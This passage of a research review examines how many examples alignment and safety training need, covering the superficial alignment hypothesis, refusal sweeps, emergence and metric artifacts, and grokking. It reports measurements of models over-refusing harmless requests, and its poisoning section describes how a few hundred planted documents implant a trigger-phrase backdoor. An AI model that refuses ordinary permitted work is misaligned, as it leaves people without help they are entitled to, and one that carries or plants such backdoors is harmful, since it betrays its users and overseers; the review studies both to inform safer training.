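The view goes back to LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The model did well as a chatbot. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

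*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides this view into three claims: knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, post-training mainly teaches style, and a small number of examples is enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task. Only the last claim concerns a data threshold. It doesn't follow from the other two, because a model could have all the knowledge a task requires and still need many examples to learn to use it.

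*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a stronger version of the hypothesis, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining. If so, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve, but a developer still doesn't know how many examples it takes to reach that limit.

Bianchi and colleagues applied the idea to safety in 2023 and found that a few hundred safety examples made Llama models much safer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that the models refused more harmless requests when trained on more than 2,000 safety examples. They also point out that Bianchi and colleagues' data included no harmless requests that look harmful.

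### Where the sweeps start

Li and colleagues ran a sweep of their own. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on between 600 and 1,800 safety examples. They tested each version on 2,000 unseen harmful requests from the same dataset and on 500 harmless ones that look harmful:

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
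|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Little changes above 1,000 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model already answers safely 97% of the time at 600 examples, the smallest size in the sweep, so any threshold lies below that. Extrapolating downward doesn't locate it. Fitting the Hill formula to the results at 600 and 1,000 examples puts the 50% point at about 100 examples, while fitting it to the results at 1,000 and 1,800 puts that point below one example.

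Every run also made two passes through its data, so training on 600 examples updated the weights 150 times and training on 1,800 updated them 450 times. Some of the early improvement could come from the extra updates.

A second sweep covers a much wider range. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. Their model was a small Qwen chatbot with 1.5 billion weights. They compared two sources of data: an existing set of 63,094 pairs, and the 5,406 of those pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with, on an adversarial test:

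| Preference pairs | Attack success, original pairs | Attack success, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| about 5,000 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

These curves do not show a low threshold followed by a plateau. If full success is a fall from 34.9% to zero, interpolation puts the filtered pairs at 10% success with about 300 pairs, 50% with 1,500 and 90% with 4,200, a transition width of 14. The original pairs reach 10% at 1,000 and 50% at about 16,000 but never reach 90%, so their transition width is more than 63.

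Much of the gap between the two sources may be due to how many useful pairs each contains. Only about 9% of the original pairs contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, so 16,000 of them include roughly 1,400 such pairs, close to the 1,500 needed with the filtered data. The number of useful pairs can't explain the whole gap, because the full original set contains every filtered pair and still left attack success at 9.9%. The other pairs seem to have made training less effective.

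The flat start is harder to interpret because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, larger sets also meant more training. They used batches of 256 pairs and two passes through the data, so a model trained on 100 pairs received only about two updates, while one trained on the full original set received about 490. The flat start may reflect too few pairs or too few updates. Guan and colleagues also ran three seeds at 100 and 200 pairs but only one at each larger size, so the exact percentages above 200 pairs are less certain.

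The smallest safety set in these studies has just ten examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, took s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, and fine-tuned it on three safety datasets. They then repeated the training with ten examples from each. The percentages are averages over three tests with harmful requests:

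| Dataset | Safe answers, no safety examples | Safe answers, 10 examples | Safe answers, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (1,000 examples) | 38.3% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples) | 38.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT (959 examples) | 38.3% | 88.4% | 98.4% |

This is the best evidence for the view, and Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But the model's developers built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot that gave safe answers 83% of the time on the same tests, and training it to reason seems to have weakened that behavior. The ten examples may have restored safe behavior the model already had, much as a single example did in *Safety at One Shot*.

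None of these studies can show how many examples a model needs to first learn refusal. Li and colleagues used a suitable model but started at 600 examples, while Xie and colleagues reported safety scores only for ten and about 1,000 examples. A more informative sweep would start with a model that has had no safety training, train it separately on sets of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 refusals, and use the same number of updates for every run.

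The type of training matters too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In one, the model learned to rank the good response above the bad one in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. Fine-tuning directly on refusals then worked. A threshold measured in preference pairs therefore can't be converted into one measured in written refusals.

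### Learning to refuse without learning when

Ten training examples of refusing harmful requests are consistent with at least two rules: refuse harmful requests, and refuse everything. Nothing in the examples favors the first rule, just as nothing in the training questions favored the right rule in the grammar experiment. This ambiguity is the main objection to small safety datasets, and adding more refusals of the same kind doesn't remove it.

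Xie and colleagues tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model answered all of them. After safety training, the share it answered was:

| Dataset | 10 examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Cutting R1-ACT from 959 examples to ten nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the model answered. But the ten examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset also includes harmless requests and reasoning about whether each request is harmful, so either the number of examples or their content could explain the drop. The DirectRefusal results suggest that content matters more, because the model refused harmless requests about as often when trained on a hundred times as many direct refusals.

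Li and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the size at 2,400 examples and changing the content. They compared harmful requests with safe responses, harmless look-alikes with helpful responses, and an even mixture. Averaged over several public tests, the results were:

| Content of the 2,400 examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
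| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Over-refusal ranged from 18% to 57% across datasets with the same number of examples. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would choose the first dataset and get a model that refuses more than half of these harmless requests.

The mixture did much better in earlier tests, which used prompts made in the same way as its training data. In those tests, training on 1,200 safety examples alone gave 12.0% over-refusal, and adding 1,200 look-alikes cut it to 1.4%. The training settings differed somewhat from those behind the 27.7% on public tests, but most of the gap is probably because the earlier test prompts were more like the training data. Results can therefore plateau on one test while there is still plenty of room for improvement on another.

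Ordinary data can also reduce over-refusal. In an early version of the Brazilian-Portuguese model Manacá, the developers greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept only 200 general examples, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests. When they later tested different mixes, raising general data from 10% to 50% of the mix lowered over-refusal from 32.4% to 5.9%, but at 60% over-refusal rose to 11.8%.

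The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the rise at the end isn't. With 34 harmless test requests, the three figures correspond to 11, 2 and 4 refusals, and each comes from a single training run. The safety scores in the scan are based on only 16 harmful requests. The developers separately tested the final model, which had about 48% general data, on 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests. The model refused 97.2% of the harmful ones and 9.2% of the harmless ones.

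Larger safety sets can also reduce a model's reasoning accuracy, though this loss, too, depends on more than the number of examples. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 upward, the model's accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They attribute the loss to the style of the examples, which came from other models. With 600 examples, having the model first rewrite them in its own words raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

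### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about small datasets on tasks with checkable answers: math, coding, questions that require several steps, and following precise instructions. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, whether the developer went from 100 examples to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. A power law has no threshold and no plateau. It can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but the curves showed no sign of leveling off after a handful of examples.

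They also trained the same Llama-3 model on either 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 math examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of school math problems and the math version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24%. The original evidence for the hypothesis relied on similar comparisons, which can reward an answer for its style even when it's wrong.

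An analysis of the mistakes partly supports both sides. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining as the data grew.

Later work supports steady improvement but not a universal law. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models on math with reinforcement learning and found that progress was regular enough to predict from the early part of a run. Results from models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights also predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-weight model would learn. Larger models learned more from the same data, though this advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion weights.

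*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that post-training has no single power law, because the result depends on the size of the base model, the amount of data, the number of trainable weights, and whether data is measured in examples or tokens. Its experiments use datasets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, so they provide little evidence about small datasets.

A more precise definition of the hypothesis may resolve part of the dispute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information it takes to reach a given score on a task. They define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can include training data, extra weights or a prompt. What a model already contains about the task is then

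information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from a language model. That is about the size of one photograph, or of 1,000 training examples compressed to about 150 bytes each.

Base models could reach strong scores, but their best performance required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter could achieve the same performance. This fits the safety studies, where the most impressive result from ten examples came from a model derived from a chatbot.

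Under this definition, reaching 60% on a task can take little information and reaching 90% far more, so the power laws don't contradict the hypothesis. But the hypothesis then no longer predicts that a few examples are enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose a program size or score that would count as superficial, so a developer still has to measure how much data a particular behavior needs.

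The evidence suggests that a model needs few examples to learn to say "I can't help with that", which is a matter of format. Deciding whether an ambiguous request is harmful takes judgment, which may improve with more data, as math does. Li and colleagues' larger comparisons gave mixed results. Increasing one set of harmful requests from 2,400 examples to 19,000 barely changed their Llama model. Increasing another dataset, which included harmless requests, from 2,400 to 262,000 cut unsafe answers from 18% to 11% and over-refusal from 37% to 29%. With a Qwen model, the same increase reduced over-refusal by about five points but left safety unchanged.

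### How far each example reaches

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evaluation Game* that it matters whether a new request resembles the training examples. It shouldn't matter much if alignment data only had to select a behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights to refuse 47 harmful prompts, then tested them on 2,999 others, sampling ten responses to each. They used the models' internal representations of the text to measure the distance from each test prompt to its nearest training prompt.

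In all three families, refusal rates varied strongly with that distance. A curve that changes with distance fitted the results far better than a constant rate. The models rarely refused ordinary harmless requests and kept their general abilities, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But the training was deliberately light, and stronger training might generalize further. The experiment also used only one small set of training prompts.

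A simple model shows what this kind of local learning would mean for a threshold. Suppose each example covers a random 2% of all harmful requests, and the model refuses any request that at least one example covers. After n examples,

share refused = 1 − 0.98^n

Coverage reaches 10% at about 5 examples, 50% at 34 and 90% at 114, a transition width of 22. If each example covers only 0.2%, all three counts are about ten times larger and the width stays the same. Local learning therefore predicts a gradual curve whose position depends on how much each example covers. Examples chosen to avoid overlap would do better, since 50 of them could cover everything in the first case.

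Wang and colleagues show that a sharp threshold can still arise in how far each example generalizes. In their simplest case, five test requests sit at equal distances around a circle, and the trainer can create variants of an example by moving it a third of the way around. This puts a variant 1/15 of the circle short of the request that is two-fifths of the way around from the example. If an example generalizes over more than 1/15 of the circle, the variant covers that request too, and the trainer can cover all five requests after seeing three. If it generalizes over less, the variants don't help, and the trainer has to see all five. A small improvement in how well a model generalizes could therefore make the same dataset much more effective.

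Alignment data can also be documents about how AI systems behave. Alignment midtraining trains a model on such documents between pretraining and post-training, in the hope of shaping the model's predictions about its own behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a model the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose the aligned action, a second trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

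The effect faded as the tests moved away from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook.
- In chat tests, the two versions with extra documents usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the version without them. On one test of concern for human well-being, the misaligned documents gave the better result.
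- When the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

This alignment dataset contains a very large number of examples, yet it had no measurable average effect on agents. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that other kinds of document might work better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used one amount of data, one collection of documents and one run per version. If a threshold for agents exists, the study doesn't show whether 340 million tokens is just below it or far below it.

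The form of the data may be part of the problem. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared conversations in which a speaker states political beliefs with documents that present claims as facts. Training on the conversations shifted the model's views, and although the shift was smaller on more distant questions, it carried over to a separate test of gender bias. Training on the documents changed the model's attitude on directly related questions but had no effect on more distant ones or on other tasks. The two sets covered different subjects, so this isn't a clean comparison of formats. Still, it gives developers a reason to try demonstrations of good behavior before they pay for many more documents about it.

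## Do the jumps survive a continuous metric?

Rescoring the same models with a continuous metric is the most direct way to test the metric view against the others. A jump should disappear if an all-or-nothing score created it, but some sign of it should remain if the model itself changed abruptly.

Two experiments described earlier, Bi and colleagues' on modular addition and Raventós and colleagues' on regression tasks, varied the training data and used a continuous measure, and both found a threshold. Most language-model results are plotted against pretraining loss, compute or training time rather than training data, so they are only indirect evidence about data thresholds.

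### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11% (e^−2.2). Du and colleagues plotted test scores against this loss. They pretrained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

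Scores rose from the start on eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and school math problems in both languages.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options. The turning point stayed in the same place. The Brier score did improve before it, but got no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving every option 25% on every question. A model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, so the early improvement may only show that the models were learning to stop favoring one letter.

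They did not rescore the math problems, where they counted only exact answers. Small errors compounding over a long answer could explain some of the flat stretch there.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that the turning point remains under a continuous metric. They again plotted scores against pretraining loss, using checkpoints of the public OpenLLaMA models. Scores on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, beat chance only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for both accuracy and a metric based on log-probability.

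Their turning points differed between tasks, however. MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 1.81 and math scores at 1.98. That gap is about as large as the one between the Llama-2 models with 7 and 34 billion weights, so the shared value of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' models is not a general rule. (Loss also depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens, so 2.2 in one study and 1.81 in the other are not comparable.)

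In both studies, what survives is a bend in the curve and not a jump. Snell and colleagues describe it with a hinge:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

where B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the slope after that. They chose this shape because it gives a definite starting point, and they cite earlier work in which an exponential curve fitted test scores well. An exponential curve has no starting point. Suppose a model's lead over chance doubles each time the loss falls by 0.1, and that it has reached 20 percentage points. Five doublings earlier the lead was 0.6 points, which is too small to see on a test of 1,000 four-option questions, where luck alone typically moves the score by 1.4 points. These results therefore show that the flat stretch isn't caused by all-or-nothing scoring, but they don't show that the ability is completely absent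 during it.

Whether a bend in the curve is enough depends on how one defines "emergent". Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the steepness of a curve should not decide the matter, and reads Du and colleagues as showing that a continuous curve can still contain a meaningful change, from below a baseline to above it. This is a reasonable way to locate a threshold, but a developer also needs to know how wide the threshold is, because a gradual climb after the bend means that every additional batch of data brings some benefit.

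A loss threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of data either. Loss falls as models grow and as they train on more text, so a larger model reaches a loss of 2.2 with fewer tokens. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion weights, on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four hard tasks. In the main experiment, models rose above chance during much longer runs. This is the closest their work comes to showing a data threshold, but the longer runs had more training steps as well as more text.

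### How wrong answers affect the score

A continuous metric can also stay flat while a model is improving. The reason is that most multiple-choice metrics compare the right answer with the wrong ones. Take four invented models answering the same question:

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Right option's share of the four | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
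| A | 1% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 25% | 0.75 | a guess |
| B | 20% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 25% | 0.75 | a guess |
| C | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 0.48 | right |
| D | 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 40% | 0.72 | wrong |

Model B gives the right option 20 times the probability that model A does. It has learned that the answer should be one of four letters, but not which one, so its share and Brier score are the same as A's. Models C and D give the right option the same probability, but only C answers correctly.

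*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely scores on individual questions track training compute, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options lowered that share to about 40%. The share changed little further with the Brier score and was lower still with accuracy.

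The wrong answers usually gain probability with compute too, but very unevenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

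This complicates the simple version of the metric view, in which a continuous score is enough to make progress smooth and predictable. It also suggests that during the flat stretch on MMLU, the raw probability of the right letter may well have been rising as the models learned the format, while its probability relative to the other letters stayed flat because the models knew none of the answers. The relative probability is the better measure of whether a model has the knowledge, and by that measure the flat stretch is real.

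Raw likelihoods may still be better for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a testbed of 25 pretraining datasets in which likelihood-style metrics made MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. If metrics from models that small help predict later MMLU scores, something relevant is improving long before accuracy rises above chance.

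In preference training for alignment, developers can track the difference in log-probability between a good response and a bad one. This metric is continuous, but it ignores every other response the model could give. That may be why Manacá learned to rank its training pairs but not to refuse.

### Sudden drops inside a smooth loss

A smooth curve can also hide jumps. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for such jumps over training time.

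Their method relies on treating a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point, and the method divides each token's change in loss among the directions of movement:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions already found. In the main experiment this gave 50 directions.
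2. For each test token and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives one curve per token for each direction. Drop directions in which the average loss rises, and for each remaining direction, drop tokens whose own loss rises.
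4. Group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.
5. Find the moment at which each curve accelerates most. If a group's average moment comes after the total loss has leveled off, count it as a hidden breakthrough.

They applied this to a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its total loss leveled off after about 1,000 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but revealed no hidden breakthroughs. It also did not isolate the skill of carrying a one, since carries made up at most 51% of any group. After they split the loss by direction, one group was 97% carries, and 36% of all groups had a hidden breakthrough. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

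This is good evidence that a smooth loss can be made up of separately timed pieces, but weaker evidence that the pieces are abrupt. Every curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the fifth step measures when a change happens, not how sharp it is. The drops also occur along single directions, and a drop in one direction can coincide with a rise in another. A token's actual loss often stayed smooth. The third step also discards about half the tokens for each direction, which makes the remaining curves look more orderly.

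A simpler check avoids these problems. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on a million individual tokens of held-out text through five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs. Loss is a continuous metric, it was measured on the model's real predictions, and the result doesn't depend on one seed. However, the study still measures these changes against training time.

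The same averaging could hide data thresholds in alignment, as with partial rules for refusal. A researcher would see them only by plotting each type of request separately.

### Breaks in word statistics

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim a jump in several continuous measures at once. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Again using training time as the axis, they tracked the average length of the words it produced, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, the variety of its vocabulary, and how far its word statistics departed from those of a random process. These measures changed together early in training, when the output turned from fragments into words. The training and validation losses showed no jump.

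Hong and Hong take the agreement between measures as evidence of a real reorganization rather than a metric artifact. But the measures aren't independent, because they all depend on whether the model produces whole words, and a word is correct only if every letter is right. A model that gets each letter right 60% of the time spells a five-letter word correctly 8% of the time, while one that gets each letter right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. Steady progress on letters could therefore produce much of the change in all the measures. It would also explain why the loss, which is scored character by character, stayed smooth. The result fits a metric artifact at least as well as it fits a real transition.

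### Steady progress inside the network

The best-known evidence for smooth progress comes from looking inside a network that groks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is a turn of 240 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210. Together they make 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90, which is 3 o'clock. The network does this with several circles at once, each turning at its own speed, or frequency.

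Knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure two quantities:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's error when researchers remove every frequency except the ones that the finished mechanism uses. It falls as the general solution takes shape.
- **Excluded loss** is the error when they remove only those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general solution, because what remains is mainly memorized answers.

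Both changed steadily during the long period when test accuracy was flat. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarizes the three phases that Nanda and colleagues found: the network memorizes its training data, builds the general mechanism, and then cleans up the memorized answers. Test performance jumps during the cleanup. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorized answers interferes with the general mechanism.

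Parity learning shows even more clearly why a continuous score can miss progress. Suppose the answer depends on whether three particular inputs out of 50 contain an odd number of ones. A network that has found two of the three still can't do better than a coin toss, because the third input flips the answer half the time. No score based on its answers, even a continuous one, could show that progress. In the example from Windows on Theory, which comes from work by Barak and colleagues (2022), only the weights improved gradually.

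Gradual formation counts against the idea that the network changes all at once. It also means that someone with the right internal measure could have seen the jump coming, although in this case the researchers needed the finished mechanism to know what to measure. The transition can still be real, because gradual causes can have abrupt effects, as when water warms steadily on a stove and then boils. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar case for in-context learning, where many attention heads develop gradually but together produce a sharp change.

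Nanda and colleagues followed a network through training, but a data threshold concerns where networks end up after training on different amounts of data. A network could move gradually toward the general solution when it has enough examples and never reach it when it has too few. The ungrokking experiments, in which networks lost a rule they had already learned, support this. A researcher could test it by plotting restricted loss at the end of training against the number of training examples. A gradual curve would favor the view that the metric creates the jump, and an abrupt one would favor a change of solution.

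### A checklist for threshold claims

A claim that some behavior has a data threshold is much more convincing if it passes five tests:

- **A continuous metric.** It should register partial progress on unseen cases, and the researcher should compare it with the value that guessing would give. For multiple-choice questions, this means reporting both the raw probability of the right answer and its share among the options.
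- **Enough test items.** A 100-request test often misses a failure that occurs 1% of the time. With 300 requests, the chance of missing it is 5%.
- **Several seeds** at each dataset size, especially near the supposed threshold.
- **A fine grid of dataset sizes.** Neighboring sizes should be closer together than the claimed transition width.
- **An internal measure**, taken at the end of training at every dataset size. For refusals, it could be how clearly the model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

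This section considers two earlier results. Bi and colleagues found a transition in modular addition at around 40% of the table, and Guan and colleagues found a fall in attack success in their sweep over safety-filtered preference pairs.

| Test | Bi and colleagues, modular addition | Guan and colleagues, preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous metric | Passes: concentration of internal activity | Fails: each response counts as compliance or not |
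| Enough test items | Passes: the measure doesn't rely on counting rare successes | Passes: a rate of 0.3% requires nearly 300 responses or more |
| Several seeds | Passes: 50 for each combination | Fails: three at 100 and 200 pairs, one at every larger size |
| Fine grid | Passes: a second, finer sweep | Passes: sizes 2 to 5 times apart, for a width of 14 |
| Internal measure | Passes | Fails: the curve records only attack success |

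The modular addition result passes every test, and the main remaining doubt is whether longer training would move the boundary. The preference-pair result passes two. Its flat start might come from too few updates or from a yes-or-no score that missed early progress. The model has only 1.5 billion weights, so a better experiment would be practical. It would use the same number of updates at every dataset size, run at least five seeds at each size between 100 and 2,000 pairs, and sample many responses per request so that the score tracks the probability of complying.

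## Is the threshold a number of examples or a share of the data?

Suppose 1,000 refusals are enough to teach a model to refuse when its training set has 100,000 examples. If the threshold is a number, 1,000 refusals will still be enough in a training set of 10 million examples. If the threshold is a share, in this case 1%, the developer will need 100,000 refusals. The difference matters most in pretraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so a required share of even 0.1% would mean 15 billion tokens of alignment data, and more for a larger corpus.

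Most experiments can't show whether the threshold is a number of examples or a share of the data, because they keep the size of the training set fixed. *GR-SAP* (2026), for example, fills a tenth of a fixed-size fine-tuning set with safety examples and finds that this is enough to preserve a model's safety training. Doubling the share would also double the number. The multiple-choice mixtures of Zhao and colleagues have the same limitation. To separate number from share, a researcher has to change the amount of other data.

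### A near-constant number of planted documents

The best evidence that the threshold is a number of examples comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest.

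The critical number therefore lies between 100 and 250, which suggests that the transition spans at most a factor of 2.5. But each setting had only three seeds, too few to measure the chance of success precisely.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, it took 50 to 90 examples to pass 80% success, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarized these runs with a fitted formula:

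success = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the set and b the number of planted examples. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number needed, whatever the target success rate. It also puts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, well below the measured range, so its shape is more useful than its exact values.

However, the number of planted examples needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, with 1,000 examples in total, the number rose from 20 to 90. Each example was its own update in these runs, so the threshold may be a number of updates rather than examples. In one of their pretraining experiments, models needed more planted examples when many of them shared an update, which is consistent with this. A developer who lowers the learning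 rate to protect a model's other abilities may therefore need more alignment data.

### A critical share for knowledge

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found something that looks like the opposite. They mixed 320,000 biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and pretrained a model with 70 million weights. The model then had to complete facts such as a person's birth city. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training data:

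| Mixing ratio | Total tokens | Times the model saw each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 billion | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 32 billion | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 32 billion | about 300 | 7% |
| 35% | 32 billion | about 350 | 28% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 45% | 32 billion | about 450 | 58% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

In the first six rows, the share and the number of exposures rise together, so either could explain the improvement. The last row helps separate the two, because the model learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures at a 20% share but learned two-fifths of the facts from 400 exposures at a 40% share.

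The result does fairly well on the checklist for threshold claims. A transition also appears in validation loss, which is a continuous metric, and three seeds gave similar curves. Changing the batch size or the learning rate didn't alter the overall pattern, although learning slowed at the lowest learning rate. As in many of the language-model results, the curve bends rather than jumps, with recall climbing steadily from about 30% upward.

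### Why a model may ignore a small source

Gu and colleagues attribute the critical ratio to the model's limited capacity. A fully trained model uses its capacity wherever that lowers the overall loss most. Facts from a source that makes up little of the data contribute little to that loss, so using all of the capacity for web text can lower it more.

A hypothetical model has 100 units of capacity. Storing all the facts takes 20 units, and each of those units lowers the loss on the fact source by 1. Web text has diminishing returns. When the model already uses m units for it, one more lowers the web loss by about 10/m. Each reduction in loss is weighted by its source's share of the data, which is r for facts and 1 − r for web text.

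| Share of facts (r) | Gain from a unit spent on facts | Gain from the 100th unit spent on web text | Units the model spends on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 9% | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 12% | 0.120 | 0.088 | 20 |

At 9%, even the least valuable unit used for web text gains more than a unit used for facts would, so the model learns no facts. At 10%, the model moves units to facts until the two gains are equal, with 90 units for web text and 10 for facts. At 12%, the model gives facts all 20 units they can use. The calculation doesn't include training time, so longer training wouldn't help.

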